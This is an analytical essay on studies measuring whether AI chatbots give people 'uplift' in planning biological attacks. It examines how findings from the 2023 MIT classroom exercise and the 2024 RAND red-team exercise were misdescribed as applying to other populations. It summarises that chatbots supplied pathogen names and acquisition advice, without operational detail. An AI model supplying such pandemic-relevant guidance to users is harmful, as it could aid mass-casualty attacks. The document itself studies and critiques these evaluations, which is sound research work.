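# AI and biological risk: when a finding about one group is cited as a finding about another

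## What these studies measure and why the participants matter

Large language models (LLMs) are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They do well on difficult biology questions, and since 2023 researchers, companies and governments have tried to find out whether the models would help someone do dangerous biological work. These studies aim to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than similar people do without it, usually with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in nearly the same sense, to mean performance beyond what internet-only resources allow.

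*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting meanings of "uplift". Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use it for any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK AI Safety Institute applies it to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which does not involve human performance. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the term a misnomer because it presumes a gain, while some uplift studies find that AI does not help.

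### The parts of an uplift study

An uplift study needs participants, a task, a control group and an outcome. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a large study led by Amazon, is a clear example. For the biology part, the researchers recruited people who had passed at least one college course in microbiology, cell biology or a related subject but had not completed a major or minor in the field. Participants had a six-hour session to write an attack plan from the point of view of a fictional attacker. Some worked with an AI model, while the control group had a search engine. Specialists who did not know which plans came from which group scored them for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' scores.

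Without a control group, a study can show that people with a chatbot made progress, but not whether they would have done as well with a search engine. Keeping the control group away from AI has become difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, notes that search engines now show AI-written text to control participants, who can also use a commercial chatbot outside study sessions. If AI helps, either kind of exposure narrows the gap between the groups, so the study underestimates how much it helps.

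### Who supplies the human performance

In a classroom exercise, students put questions to chatbots and report the answers. The results show how those students performed, and there may be nothing to compare them with. The best-known exercise, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023, had no control group.

In a planning exercise, participants write out how they would carry out a project and specialists grade the document, but nobody makes anything. A hurried reader can easily confuse the participants with the graders. When Gupta and colleagues report that some AI-assisted plans earned "expert-level" ratings for the model's instruction, the experts are the graders. The participants had taken about one college course.

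A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that an AI model answers alone and is scored on. Where there are human scores for comparison, they often come from specialists working without the model. Nobody answers with the help of AI, so a benchmark score does not measure uplift for any group. Yet Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that people often read scores on expert-written, technically worded questions as predictions of how useful a model would be to novices. Such questions can be used in an uplift study by giving them to people, some with AI and some without, as Zhang and colleagues did with novices.

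In a wet-lab trial, participants handle cells, DNA and reagents in a laboratory, and the outcome is whether a physical sample meets the standard. These trials are expensive and rare. Hong and colleagues ran the largest one, with beginners, in the summer of 2025.

Each study defines "novice" differently. In the laboratory trial, it meant someone with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. In the biology part of the Amazon study, it meant someone with anything from a first college course to an unfinished degree. A second-year biology student could qualify as a novice in both, but newspaper readers probably don't picture such a student when they see the word.

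### From the people studied to the people meant

The study population is the people who took part, as described in the methods section. The target population is the people a later claim is about. In misuse research the two are almost never the same, because researchers cannot recruit terrorists. Drawing on Paskov's interviews with 16 specialists who have run uplift studies, Paskov and colleagues report that researchers use students, professionals or domain experts as stand-ins for real adversaries, whose motives and constraints differ. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) expect most laboratory studies to rely on college students, who tend to be motivated and already familiar with AI.

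A mismatch between the participants and the target population would not matter if AI helped everyone by the same amount. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) explains that it matters when the effect varies from person to person and the traits that make it vary are more or less common in the study than in the target population. Skill in biology may well be one of those traits.

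The arithmetic is a weighted average:

*average effect in the target population = (share of experts × effect on experts) + (share of novices × effect on novices)*

With more skill levels, the sum has one term for each level. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives the general version, which takes each level's effect from the study and its share from the target population. It depends on two conditions. The first is that the study included people at every skill level found in the target population. Suppose a study tested only experts and found a gain of 20 percentage points, and nine-tenths of the target population are novices. The average effect is then 0.1 × 20 plus 0.9 × the effect on novices, which is unknown. Testing another thousand experts would make the estimate for experts more precise but would not measure the effect on novices.

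The other condition, which is harder to check, is that AI has the same effect on people of a given level inside and outside the study. A hostile person with a biology student's training may have more time, less money, or much more practice with chatbots than the student. Strictly, the "levels" in the formula should separate people by skill, the most visible factor, and by everything else that changes the effect.

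### An invented example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AI raises experts' success rate at a laboratory task from 40% to 60%, and novices' from 1% to 3%. Experts gain more percentage points (20, compared with 2 for novices), but the novices' success rate triples while the experts' rises by half.

Suppose that only the experts took part, and we want to estimate the result for novices. Adding the experts' 20-point difference to the novices' 1% baseline gives 21%, which is seven times the true figure. Applying the experts' ratio instead gives 1.5%, which is half the true figure. The same correct finding about experts can therefore lead to false alarm or false reassurance about novices. Estimating the experts' result from the novices' also fails. The novices' ratio gives 120%, which is impossible, and their difference gives 42%, which is too low.

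Mixed populations fall in between:

| Share of experts in the population | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |
| 50% | 20.5% | 31.5% | 11 points | 1.54 |
| 10% | 4.9% | 8.7% | 3.8 points | 1.78 |
| 0% | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3 |

The differences follow the formula directly. With one expert in ten, the difference is 0.1 × 20 plus 0.9 × 2, or 3.8. Averaging the ratios of 1.5 and 3 in the same way would give 2.85 for that row, but the true ratio is 1.78. Colnet and colleagues explain that a ratio for a whole population weights each group by its share of the successes that would have happened anyway. In this row, experts are a tenth of the people but account for about four-fifths of those successes. A reader therefore cannot adjust a ratio to a new population without knowing how each group does unaided.

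The choice of measure also affects how large an effect seems. "AI triples novices' chances" and "AI helps two more novices in a hundred" describe the same invented result. Colnet and colleagues cite research in which the measure used to report an effect changed how willing doctors were to treat, and they note that newspapers mostly report the relative figure. Neither figure is enough to decide how worried to be, because the number of people attempting the task also matters. If 1,000 experts and 100,000 novices attempted it, AI would produce 200 additional successes among the experts and 2,000 among the novices, even though the average gain per novice is much smaller.

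The same numbers show why null results are easy to misread. A null result is a study that finds no statistically significant difference, which is not the same as showing there is none. With 100 novices in each group, we would expect about one success without AI and three with it. That gap is weak evidence, because if AI made no difference and both groups had a true success rate of 2%, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in roughly four studies out of ten. By the usual approximation, a study needs about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the experts' gain, and about 770 per group to detect the novices'. A study of ordinary size could easily find a significant effect in experts but not in novices, even if AI had tripled the novices' success rate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against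 reading a non-significant result as evidence of no effect unless the study's power and precision support that reading.

### Would AI help novices more, or less?

One could hope to skip all this by knowing in advance which way the effect runs. There are decent arguments in both directions.

One view is that a study of experts understates how much AI would help everyone else, because a chatbot's explanation of a method may teach a beginner the whole method but adds little for an expert who already knows it.

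But a person needs some knowledge to use advice well. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts can discard bad suggestions and ask precise questions. Skill with AI also matters, separately from skill in biology. One specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might do well after six months of learning it.

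Both arguments could hold, and the gain could then be largest among people with intermediate expertise, who know enough to follow instructions but not enough to do without them. The kind of task probably matters too. A novice can copy a model's correct answer to a written question, but copying isn't enough for a procedure that depends on steady hands and experience in recognising healthy cells. Establishing whether the gain rises or falls with expertise therefore requires evidence about the group and task in question.

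### Citation drift

Citation drift is a change in what a finding is said to show as people repeat it. In the kind that matters here, people repeat the same number but apply it to a different group from the one studied.

The closest thing researchers have measured is quotation error in medicine, where a claim misrepresents the source it cites. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and estimated an error rate of 16.9%. About half of the errors were serious, and the rate had not improved since the 1980s. The figure covers all kinds of quotation error, so it does not show how often a finding about one group is cited as a finding about another. It does suggest that carelessness could explain much of this misrepresentation, without any intent to mislead.

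The original paper can itself describe a finding too broadly. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, a 2024 systematic review, distinguishes two ways this can happen. Researchers may study 100 American smokers and draw a conclusion about "smokers". Or they may study only American men who smoke but describe the sample itself as "smokers", which removes the limitation before anyone quotes the paper. Writing conclusions in the past tense may not help much either. *Generics in science communication* reports that lay readers took past-tense conclusions to apply considerably more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, so the public may read "novices did better with AI" as "novices do better with AI".

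For studies of AI and biology, four directions of drift matter:

- From students to the general public. Some students obtain information from a chatbot, and in the retelling "anyone" can.
- From experts to novices, as alarm. Trained biologists do better with AI, or a model outscores them on a test, and the retelling is about dangerous amateurs.
- From experts to novices, as reassurance. AI makes no clear difference to experts, and the retelling has it making no difference to beginners.
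- From novices to experts, as reassurance. AI makes no clear difference to beginners, and the retelling treats it as harmless in trained hands too.

Writers who cite these studies as reassurance often make two mistakes. They treat a null result as proof of no effect, and then they apply that conclusion to people nobody tested.

Reasoning from one group to another is still legitimate, and it is unavoidable when nobody can recruit the target population. Unlike drift, it comes with a transfer argument, which gives reasons to think that a result in the study population also holds in the target population. Gupta and colleagues give such reasons for their choice of participants. They excluded people with no training because such people could not act on a model's instructions, and they excluded skilled people because safety policies focus on people whom a model would newly enable. They add that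 including skilled people would inflate the measured effect. Readers can check these reasons only because the paper states them. The last one looks weak, because in a study with a comparable control group, both groups would have similar existing skill, which would cancel out in the comparison.

A study of experts can support a conclusion about the level novices will reach with AI much better than one about how much AI will help them. If experts with AI still fail at a task, it is reasonable to expect that novices with AI will fail too, because experts' performance is a plausible ceiling for beginners. But if AI added nothing for experts, it could still help novices. The experts may have gained nothing because they already knew what the model had to offer, and in that case their result is very little evidence about people who did not.

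## The 2023 MIT classroom exercise and the claim that AI helps untrained people

Many claims that AI helps untrained people do dangerous biology go back to a one-hour classroom exercise at MIT. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) reported the exercise. People can use "dual-use" technology for good or for harm. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, conceived the study and drafted the paper.

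### What the class did

The participants were non-scientist students and instructors from a course called Safeguarding the Future. They worked in three groups of three to four, or roughly nine to twelve people in all. The paper doesn't give an exact total or the number of instructors. Class members with graduate-level training in the sciences did not take part. The participants had no relevant technical background in the life sciences, but they had already heard experts talk about biological risk and were familiar with the idea of a deliberate pandemic.

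Each group had one hour and one computer for using the chatbots, which included GPT-4 (with a limit of 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and some open-source models. The groups tried to get the chatbots to guide them through conceiving, designing and acquiring an agent likely to cause a pandemic. Members could also use search engines on their own devices. At the end, each group reported what it had found and how much careful prompting it had needed, and the paper was based on those reports. The exercise involved no laboratory work and had no control group.

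The authors are open about most of this. In the methods section they call the study a "qualitative classroom exercise", not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments with detailed records. They write that the only replication was that three groups worked independently.

Between them, the three groups got the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, an explanation of how scientists make such viruses from synthetic DNA, links to published protocols, and advice on obtaining equipment, materials and outside help. Two of the pathogens came up in all three groups, and the other two came up in one group each. The advice about hiring outside specialists followed a question from a single group. The abstract combines these results into one list of what "the chatbots" did in one hour, so a reader could easily suppose that every group got all of it.

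The paper also reports that the students lacked the laboratory skills to make a pathogen and did not have time to ask a chatbot to take them through a protocol. The chatbots missed a requirement for making one of the viruses. The paper concludes that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". It attributes this mainly to how little the public knows about which pathogens would reliably cause a pandemic, and less to any weakness in the chatbots or strength in their safeguards.

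### How the people changed in the retelling

Axios published *Another AI threat* ten days after the paper appeared, and MIT News, the university's news office, posted a short summary of that article. The Decoder, a website that covers AI, drew directly on the paper for its article *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses*.

A US senator's office then used the exercise to support legislation. In July 2023, Senators Ted Budd, a Republican, and Edward Markey, a Democrat, introduced two bills on AI and biological threats. *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, from Budd's office, includes a sentence about the MIT study in its background notes. In September, Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, described the exercise in an article also available from the Heinrich Böll Foundation as *Threats Like AI-Aided Bioweapons Confound Policymakers*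 (2023). When the senators reintroduced one of the bills in February 2025, Budd's office reused its sentence about the study in *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025).

| Where | Exact words | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, methods section | "non-scientist students and instructors" | Nothing yet: these are the people who took part |
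| Soice and colleagues, discussion | "Highly intelligent students without any relevant technical background in the life sciences" | The instructors disappear |
| Soice and colleagues, abstract | "people with little or no laboratory training" | Students become people in general |
| Soice and colleagues, summary | "people without laboratory training to identify, acquire, and release viruses" | The claim now extends to releasing a virus |
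| Axios, June 2023 | "MIT researchers asked undergraduate students" | The students acquire a level of study |
| MIT News, on the Axios article | "MIT researchers and an undergraduate class found" | The class joins the researchers |
| The Decoder, headline | "people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses" | Looking up information becomes making a virus |
| Senator Ted Budd, July 2023 | "conducted by students"; "help people without laboratory training to develop viruses" | The participants become the researchers |
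| Heinrich Böll Foundation, from Roll Call, September 2023 | "a study the students wrote"; "design a deadly new pandemic outbreak in an hour" | The students complete the task |
| Senator Ted Budd, February 2025 | The same sentence as in July 2023 | Nothing |

The change from a dozen members of an MIT class to "people without laboratory training" first appears in the paper itself. It is the largest change of group in the table. Later writers altered the students' level, their role and what they achieved, but they took the wider population from the paper.

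The phrase is also misleading because the exercise included no laboratory work. Participants typed questions and read the answers, so their lack of laboratory training could not have hindered them. Mentioning it makes it sound as if the task required that training and they had managed without it.

The paper does not give the students' level of study. The rule that people with graduate-level science training should abstain suggests that some members of the class had such training, and one author was at Harvard's Graduate School of Design, but neither fact establishes who was in the three groups. Esvelt spoke to Axios, so the description of the students as undergraduates may have come from him, but readers cannot confirm it from the paper. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed and rather sceptical review, also lists the participants' expertise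 as "Undergraduate" in its table of studies. The word probably makes the result sound more alarming, since readers will picture someone younger and less experienced than a graduate student in management, for example.

Axios also reported that the chatbots had provided information "not commonly known among experts", and MIT News repeated the claim. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which Soice and colleagues write that the suggested protocols "are the same ones that an expert would identify". The claim could again have come from an interview.

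**Students as researchers.** Budd's sentence is partly right. Students did the prompting, and some of the authors may have been students. But Esvelt conceived the study and drafted the paper, and two of his colleagues supervised the investigation. The mistake affects more than credit because it also changes who readers think was studied. A reader who believes students conducted the study will presume that they tested a separate group, the "people without laboratory training" in the second half of the sentence, but no such group existed.

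The rest of the sentence closely follows the paper's own summary. According to the summary, AI "threatens to allow people without laboratory training to identify, acquire, and release viruses". Budd's office wrote that the study "found" that chatbots "can help" the same people "to develop viruses". "Develop" is arguably no stronger than "acquire, and release", but the office presented a warning about what might happen as a finding about what does happen. A staff member who checked the sentence against the summary would have seen a fairly good match, and would have needed the methods section to see that the group was wrong.

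The release also dates a well-known paper on AI and chemical weapons to 2019 instead of 2022, which suggests carelessness. Both errors remained from July 2023 to February 2025. Senator Edward Markey's *Markey, Budd Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025) has the same text, and Tampa Free Press' *North Carolina, Massachusetts Lawmakers Intro Bill To Address Biological, Chemical Weapons* reported the claim about a study "conducted by students" as news. By then the exercise was about twenty months old, and the present tense in "can help" obscured its age.

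Roll Call's account of what the students achieved departs furthest from the paper. Its reporter wrote that the students showed they could design a new pandemic outbreak in an hour. The authors had written that chatbots could not guide non-experts through causing a pandemic, "and certainly not in the course of an hour". The pathogens were not new either, since scientists already knew all four well. The article appeared about two months after Budd's first release and, like that release, wrongly described the students as the study's authors, but nothing shows that the reporter relied on it.

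Other coverage was more careful, at least below the headline. Business Insider's *AI chatbots helped college students come up with new pandemic pathogens* (2023) makes the same mistake about new pathogens in its title, but the article includes the paper's caveat that chatbots could not yet help someone without expertise carry out such an attack. The Decoder put the broad claim in its headline but correctly described a classroom exercise with non-scientist students at MIT, though it attributed the work to "Cambridge and Harvard Universities", apparently because MIT is in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A report by Science|Business, a news service on research policy, described three groups of students without life-science training and noted that the chatbots left out key steps.

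### Official and policy documents that cite it

The senators' release is unusual among official documents in how it treats the exercise. The first to cite it was probably a letter of 22 June 2023, in which Senators Edward Markey (2023) and Gary Peters asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to study the harms of generative AI. They cited the paper and two other sources for the statement that "AI could help create chemical and biological weapons". They did not specify who might receive that help, so the statement cannot misdescribe a group. Markey's (2023) own release announcing the July bills did not cite the exercise.

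A much better citation appears in *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences* (Kuiken, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report. Kuiken wrote that students in an MIT course "were asked to investigate whether AI chatbots could provide information" of use in causing a pandemic, and listed what the chatbots supplied. He presented the finding as one about those students. He added that others may object that having information does not mean having the scientific and technical ability to cause harm with it. However, the report does not mention that only about a dozen people took part or that there was no control group.

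Batalis avoided the problem in *AI and Biorisk*, a late-2023 explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, by making the claim about the chatbots. She wrote that "an initial assessment" showed that they can identify potential pandemic pathogens and ways to acquire them. She added that it was unclear whether, or by how much, they improve on an internet search. Her version is shorter than the one in the senators' release and much easier to defend, so lack of space does not explain the release's errors.

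Officials seem to have largely stopped citing the exercise since then. The text of the Congressional Research Service's current short briefing for members of Congress, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (updated November 2026), does not mention it.

### Can the class stand in for the public?

The paper's wording can be defended. The worry was about non-experts, so the exercise tested non-experts. Like most people, the participants had no training in biology. On this view, "people without laboratory training" merely names the trait they shared with the public.

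The defence works for one part of the finding. A chatbot cannot identify the person typing, so if it answers an MIT student's question about pathogens, it will probably give much the same answer to anyone who asks in the same words. The exercise therefore supports the general claim that widely available chatbots in mid-2023 would give this kind of information to people who were not biologists. A dozen participants are enough for that, because a single case shows that something is possible. Batalis cited the paper for roughly this claim.

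The exercise's results are hard to generalize to other untrained people, because the chatbots' answers depended on the questions. The groups asked which pathogens were dangerous, then how scientists obtain them, then what equipment they would need, and in one case what to do about their own lack of skill. The participants had advantages that most of the public lacks in thinking of such questions and noticing when an answer doesn't help. They were in a class at one of the world's most selective universities, and the paper describes the students as highly intelligent. They had chosen a course on this subject and had heard experts discuss it. Some group members were instructors.

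They also worked together. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a person working alone has a 20% chance of obtaining some piece of information within the hour. If four people each make an independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

*1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59*

With three such groups, or twelve people, the chance that at least one person finds the information is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. A list pooled from all three groups would therefore very probably include something that four out of five individuals would have missed. The real groups shared one computer, so their members did not make independent attempts, and the true effect of teamwork could be smaller. But readers cannot infer what one person would have found from the pooled list in the paper's abstract.

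Three groups are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely, even if they had been a random sample of such groups. If only 37% of groups would obtain a given piece of information, all three would still obtain it about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so a result that all three groups shared does not rule out a rate that low. The uncertainty is greater where only one group succeeded. Exactly one success in three would happen about a quarter of the time if the true rate were 10%, and about a tenth of the time if it were 80%. These rates are for groups like the three in the exercise, and applying them to the general public would require a further inference.

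Someone worried about terrorism could reply that the relevant comparison is with the few people who would actually try, rather than with the average member of the public. Those few might be clever, determined and willing to spend months on it, so students with one hour and a cap on their GPT-4 questions may have done worse than they would. This argument is reasonable, and it makes the MIT class a more plausible proxy for the most capable untrained attackers than for the public at large. But those attackers are a small and unusual group, which the phrase "people without laboratory training" does not convey.

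Specialists also disagree about whether untrained attackers are the main concern. Nazish Jeffery of the Federation of American Scientists told Science|Business that an average person lacks the laboratory know-how to turn a chatbot's output into something real, and that acquiring it takes years. Oliver Crook, an Oxford researcher who develops AI tools for biology, was more worried about people who already have doctoral-level training and could move into unfamiliar fields. The exercise is not evidence about Crook's concern, because it excluded people with that training. Esvelt's later conversations with chatbots, which the MIT Media Lab has publicised, don't show what untrained people could do, since he is a trained biologist.

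The exercise recorded how well students did with chatbots, but it had no control group, so it cannot show whether chatbots helped them or anyone else. This is Peppin and colleagues' main criticism of the study. The students would probably have found a good deal without chatbots, because much of what they received was links to published papers and facts from public websites. They could also use search engines during the hour, so some of the steps they reported may not have depended on a chatbot.

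The choice of participants doesn't show whether an uplift estimate would be too high or too low, since less able people could gain more from a chatbot than these students did, or less. The exercise had no control group, so the size of the uplift is unknown. Because it could be large, the missing control group is not a reason to play down the risk.

Chatbots have also become far more capable since 2023, and their safeguards have changed, so the answers and refusals the class received are no longer a good guide to what a similar class would get today. Controlled trials with novices, such as those by Zhang and colleagues on written tasks and Hong and colleagues in a laboratory, are better evidence on whether AI helps untrained people.

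## The 2024 RAND planning exercise: mixed research teams cited as a result about everyone

The MIT exercise had no control group. Later in 2023, RAND ran a much longer exercise that did have one. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports no significant difference between attack plans written with a chatbot and those written without one.

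Writers have since cited this null result as if it covered terrorists, ChatGPT users or people in general, and one 2026 review lists it among studies of novices. Forty-five researchers wrote the plans, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Most worked in teams that deliberately mixed skills.

### How the exercise worked

Each of the 12 main teams had three members. RAND suggested but did not require that each team include a strategist, at least one person with relevant biology experience and one with experience of LLMs. Mouton and colleagues mention that knowledge of dual-use biology varied among the participants.

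The members played attackers in one of four invented scenarios, involving a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction with political allies or a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and a chatbot that RAND called LLM A, and a third had the internet and LLM B. RAND did not say which models these were. It assigned the teams at random. The teams did no laboratory work, and each had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per member, to write an operational plan.

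Four specialists in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists judged biological feasibility and the security specialists judged operational feasibility. The overall "viability" score is the geometric mean of the two:

*viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)*

A plan with a 5 and a 1 gets 2.2, while a plan with two 3s gets 3.0, because an attack needs both parts to work.

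| Teams | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main teams, scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Main teams, scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Main teams, scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Main teams, scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average of main teams | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |
| Extra teams with little biology or AI experience, scenario 3 | No such team | 2.12 | 1.25 |
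| Extra team with AI experience only, scenario 3 | No such team | No such team | 5.24 |

The main teams' plans averaged 3.52 with the internet alone and 3.30 with either chatbot. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Neither chatbot had a significant effect when analyzed separately. No plan in either group reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale, which starts at 7.

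The comparison rests on 12 plans, four without AI and eight with it, and that is very few. The scores in the table allow a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI:

*−0.22 ± 2.24 × 0.46 ≈ −1.25 to +0.8*

Here 0.46 is the standard error and 2.24 is the multiplier for a sample this small. The data are therefore compatible with AI making plans more than a point worse or most of a point better. Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0. That slightly overstates the study's sensitivity. An observed gap of one point would be close to the threshold for significance, so a study of this size would miss a true effect of one point roughly half the time.

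### The three extra teams

RAND also ran three teams outside the main comparison, all working on scenario 3 with a chatbot. Two of them, which RAND called "crimson cells", had relevant operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs. Their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15.

RAND added the last team, the "black cell", after seeing other teams struggle to get useful help from the chatbots. Its members were highly experienced with LLMs and had no background in biology or operations. Their plan scored 5.24, the highest of the 15. However, only four specialists scored it, and they did so without the formal discussion round, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With half a point taken off, the plan would score about 4.7 and rank second.

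After reading the chat logs and talking to the team, Mouton and colleagues concluded that the biological part of the plan owed its score mainly to diligent reading of scientific papers, not to the team's skill with chatbots. They also concluded that the team had not relied on the chatbot for its central tactics.

Three teams used the same chatbot on the same scenario and scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24, a spread of about four points. The average difference between the main teams with and without AI was 0.22. Mouton and colleagues conclude that team composition appears to be a greater source of variability than access to an LLM. With so few teams of each kind, and lighter scoring for the best one, some of the spread could be luck.

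The exercise gives no estimate of uplift for novices, because no comparable inexperienced team worked with the internet alone. Mouton and colleagues' table of results for the extra teams could be misread as giving one, because it puts the two inexperienced teams 1.45 and 2.32 points below "internet only" in the same format as the real comparisons. But that internet-only team was one of the mixed main teams, so the gap combines any effect of AI with any effect of inexperience, and the two cannot be separated. Mouton and colleagues state that the results do not quantify how much worse these teams might have done without AI, and that testing people with little knowledge of biology "was not a primary focus of the research".

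### Role-players reported as terrorists

RAND itself was the first to apply the result to a different group. On the day of publication, 25 January 2024, its policy newsletter carried *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), which describes "teams of experts, role-playing as malicious nonstate actors". Two paragraphs later, it concludes that current LLMs do not increase the operational risk of an attack "by a nonstate actor". The conclusion is about actual nonstate actors, although the exercise used researchers playing that role.

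"Teams of experts" is also imprecise. A main team needed only one member with biology experience, and two of the extra teams had almost none, although Mouton and colleagues call the participants "expert red teamers" (a red team is a group that plays the adversary). A reader who takes "experts" to mean biologists will picture a more specialised group than RAND assembled. The short abstract that RAND attached to the study avoids this problem because it doesn't mention the participants, and states that using existing LLMs "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack".

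These broad statements come from the report itself. Mouton and colleagues list among their key findings that attack planning "currently lies beyond" what LLMs can assist with, and they write in the body that LLMs do not appear to significantly increase the risks. People who quote the study mostly quote the front page, but the last paragraph is much more careful. It limits the result to the study's methodology and adds that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

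DailyAI, a news site, covered the study the next day. Its article mentions "participants" but never describes them, and it omits the extra teams. It says the researchers examined how a malicious nonstate actor might "build" a weapon, when they had examined planning. It also concludes that ChatGPT "isn't going to tell you anything you can't already Google", although the result was about mixed research teams rather than people in general, and RAND had not named the two chatbots. The article does include Mouton's warning that later models might do better.

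The forum discussion went better because readers could correct the post. Lizka (2024) opens *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, by asking whether AI makes it easier for "people" to carry out attacks, though the method summary does describe the participants as researchers. A commenter quoted the passage on the high-scoring extra team, and Lizka agreed that the summary should have mentioned the extra teams. The post now mentions them in parentheses and links to the comment. Another reader pointed out that the chatbots had their safeguards in place, so the result might not apply to a model whose safeguards can be removed.

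At least one retelling was more alarming than the original. Mouton and colleagues mention as background that a university laboratory could recreate a dangerous virus for as little as $100,000. *AI ramps up threat of low cost biological weapons*, an article about terrorists on the technology site Techstrong.ai, gives the same sum as the cost of developing a biological weapon "with guidance supplied by AI". The original figure concerned neither AI nor terrorists. The writer may have been working from RAND's October 2023 methodology report, published before RAND had any scores to report. That could explain the article's general tone, but not the changed meaning of the figure.

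### One study counted twice

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created, cited the RAND study within days. *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), a short NSCEB staff paper, states that LLMs "do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon", on the grounds that they offer nothing beyond what is already on the internet. It cites two sources for this claim, a magazine article and the RAND study. The claim names no group of users, and "creation" goes further than the planning that RAND tested.

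The staff's omission of this distinction from their main claim about LLMs is odd, because they make it elsewhere in the same paper. They tell policymakers to consider a user's skill, "from amateur to expert", and include a table with separate entries for amateurs and experts. One risk they list for amateurs is that an LLM could persuade them they know everything they need.

Other writers then treated the commission's sentence as independent support for RAND. Peppin and colleagues conclude from the available studies that LLMs do not meaningfully increase the risk that "an actor" could plan and conduct an attack, and they write that the commission "echoed" this. But the commission's sentence rests partly on one of the studies they had just reviewed. *Enhancing biosecurity with language models*, a forum post, lists the RAND study and the commission's paper as two reports that claimed no effect.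 A reader who counts citations will therefore overestimate how much evidence exists.

Peppin and colleagues accurately describe the RAND participants as having "varying degrees of expertise" with LLMs and biology. Because people with different levels of skill worked on the same plan, the study cannot show how the effect of AI varies with expertise, though the description could suggest that it does.

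The sample size can lead to a similar mistake. RAND's main comparison involved 36 people, who worked in teams and produced 12 plans, and the other nine people were in the extra teams. OpenAI's 100 participants worked alone. Peppin and colleagues compare the two studies by number of participants, giving RAND's as 45 and remarking that OpenAI's study was more than twice as large.

### The argument over open-weight models

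In 2024 policymakers in Washington were debating open-weight models, which developers publish so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The RAND result was useful to people who opposed restrictions. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, published *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* in April 2024. It quotes RAND as concluding that LLMs do not increase the risk of an attack "by a non-state actor" and argues that banning open-source models "would have been a severe overreaction". It doesn't mention who took part in the RAND exercise.

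ITIF also presents the study as nearly reversing RAND's position from the year before. Mouton and colleagues describe the earlier publication as their "original methodology document". It set out how they would test the question, so there was no earlier result on uplift to overturn. ITIF then cites OpenAI's study and the commission's paper as further agreement, which again counts the RAND study twice.

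The RAND study is also limited as evidence about open-weight models, because Mouton and colleagues did not test models retrained for the purpose or models without safeguards. They thought such models might be less capable at the time, but said that later versions could be both more proficient and less restricted. A ban on open-weight models may still have been a bad idea in 2024, for reasons unrelated to this study.

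The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department's advisers on telecommunications and the internet, reported on open-weight models in July 2024. The report's chapter *Public Safety* describes the danger as "non-experts" using AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It cites the RAND study five times, and several of those citations are cautious. One supports the statement that it "remains unclear" how much open models add to other sources, and another supports the statement that past evaluations may not cover all the available models. The chapter also lists the user's technical expertise among the factors that could change the answer.

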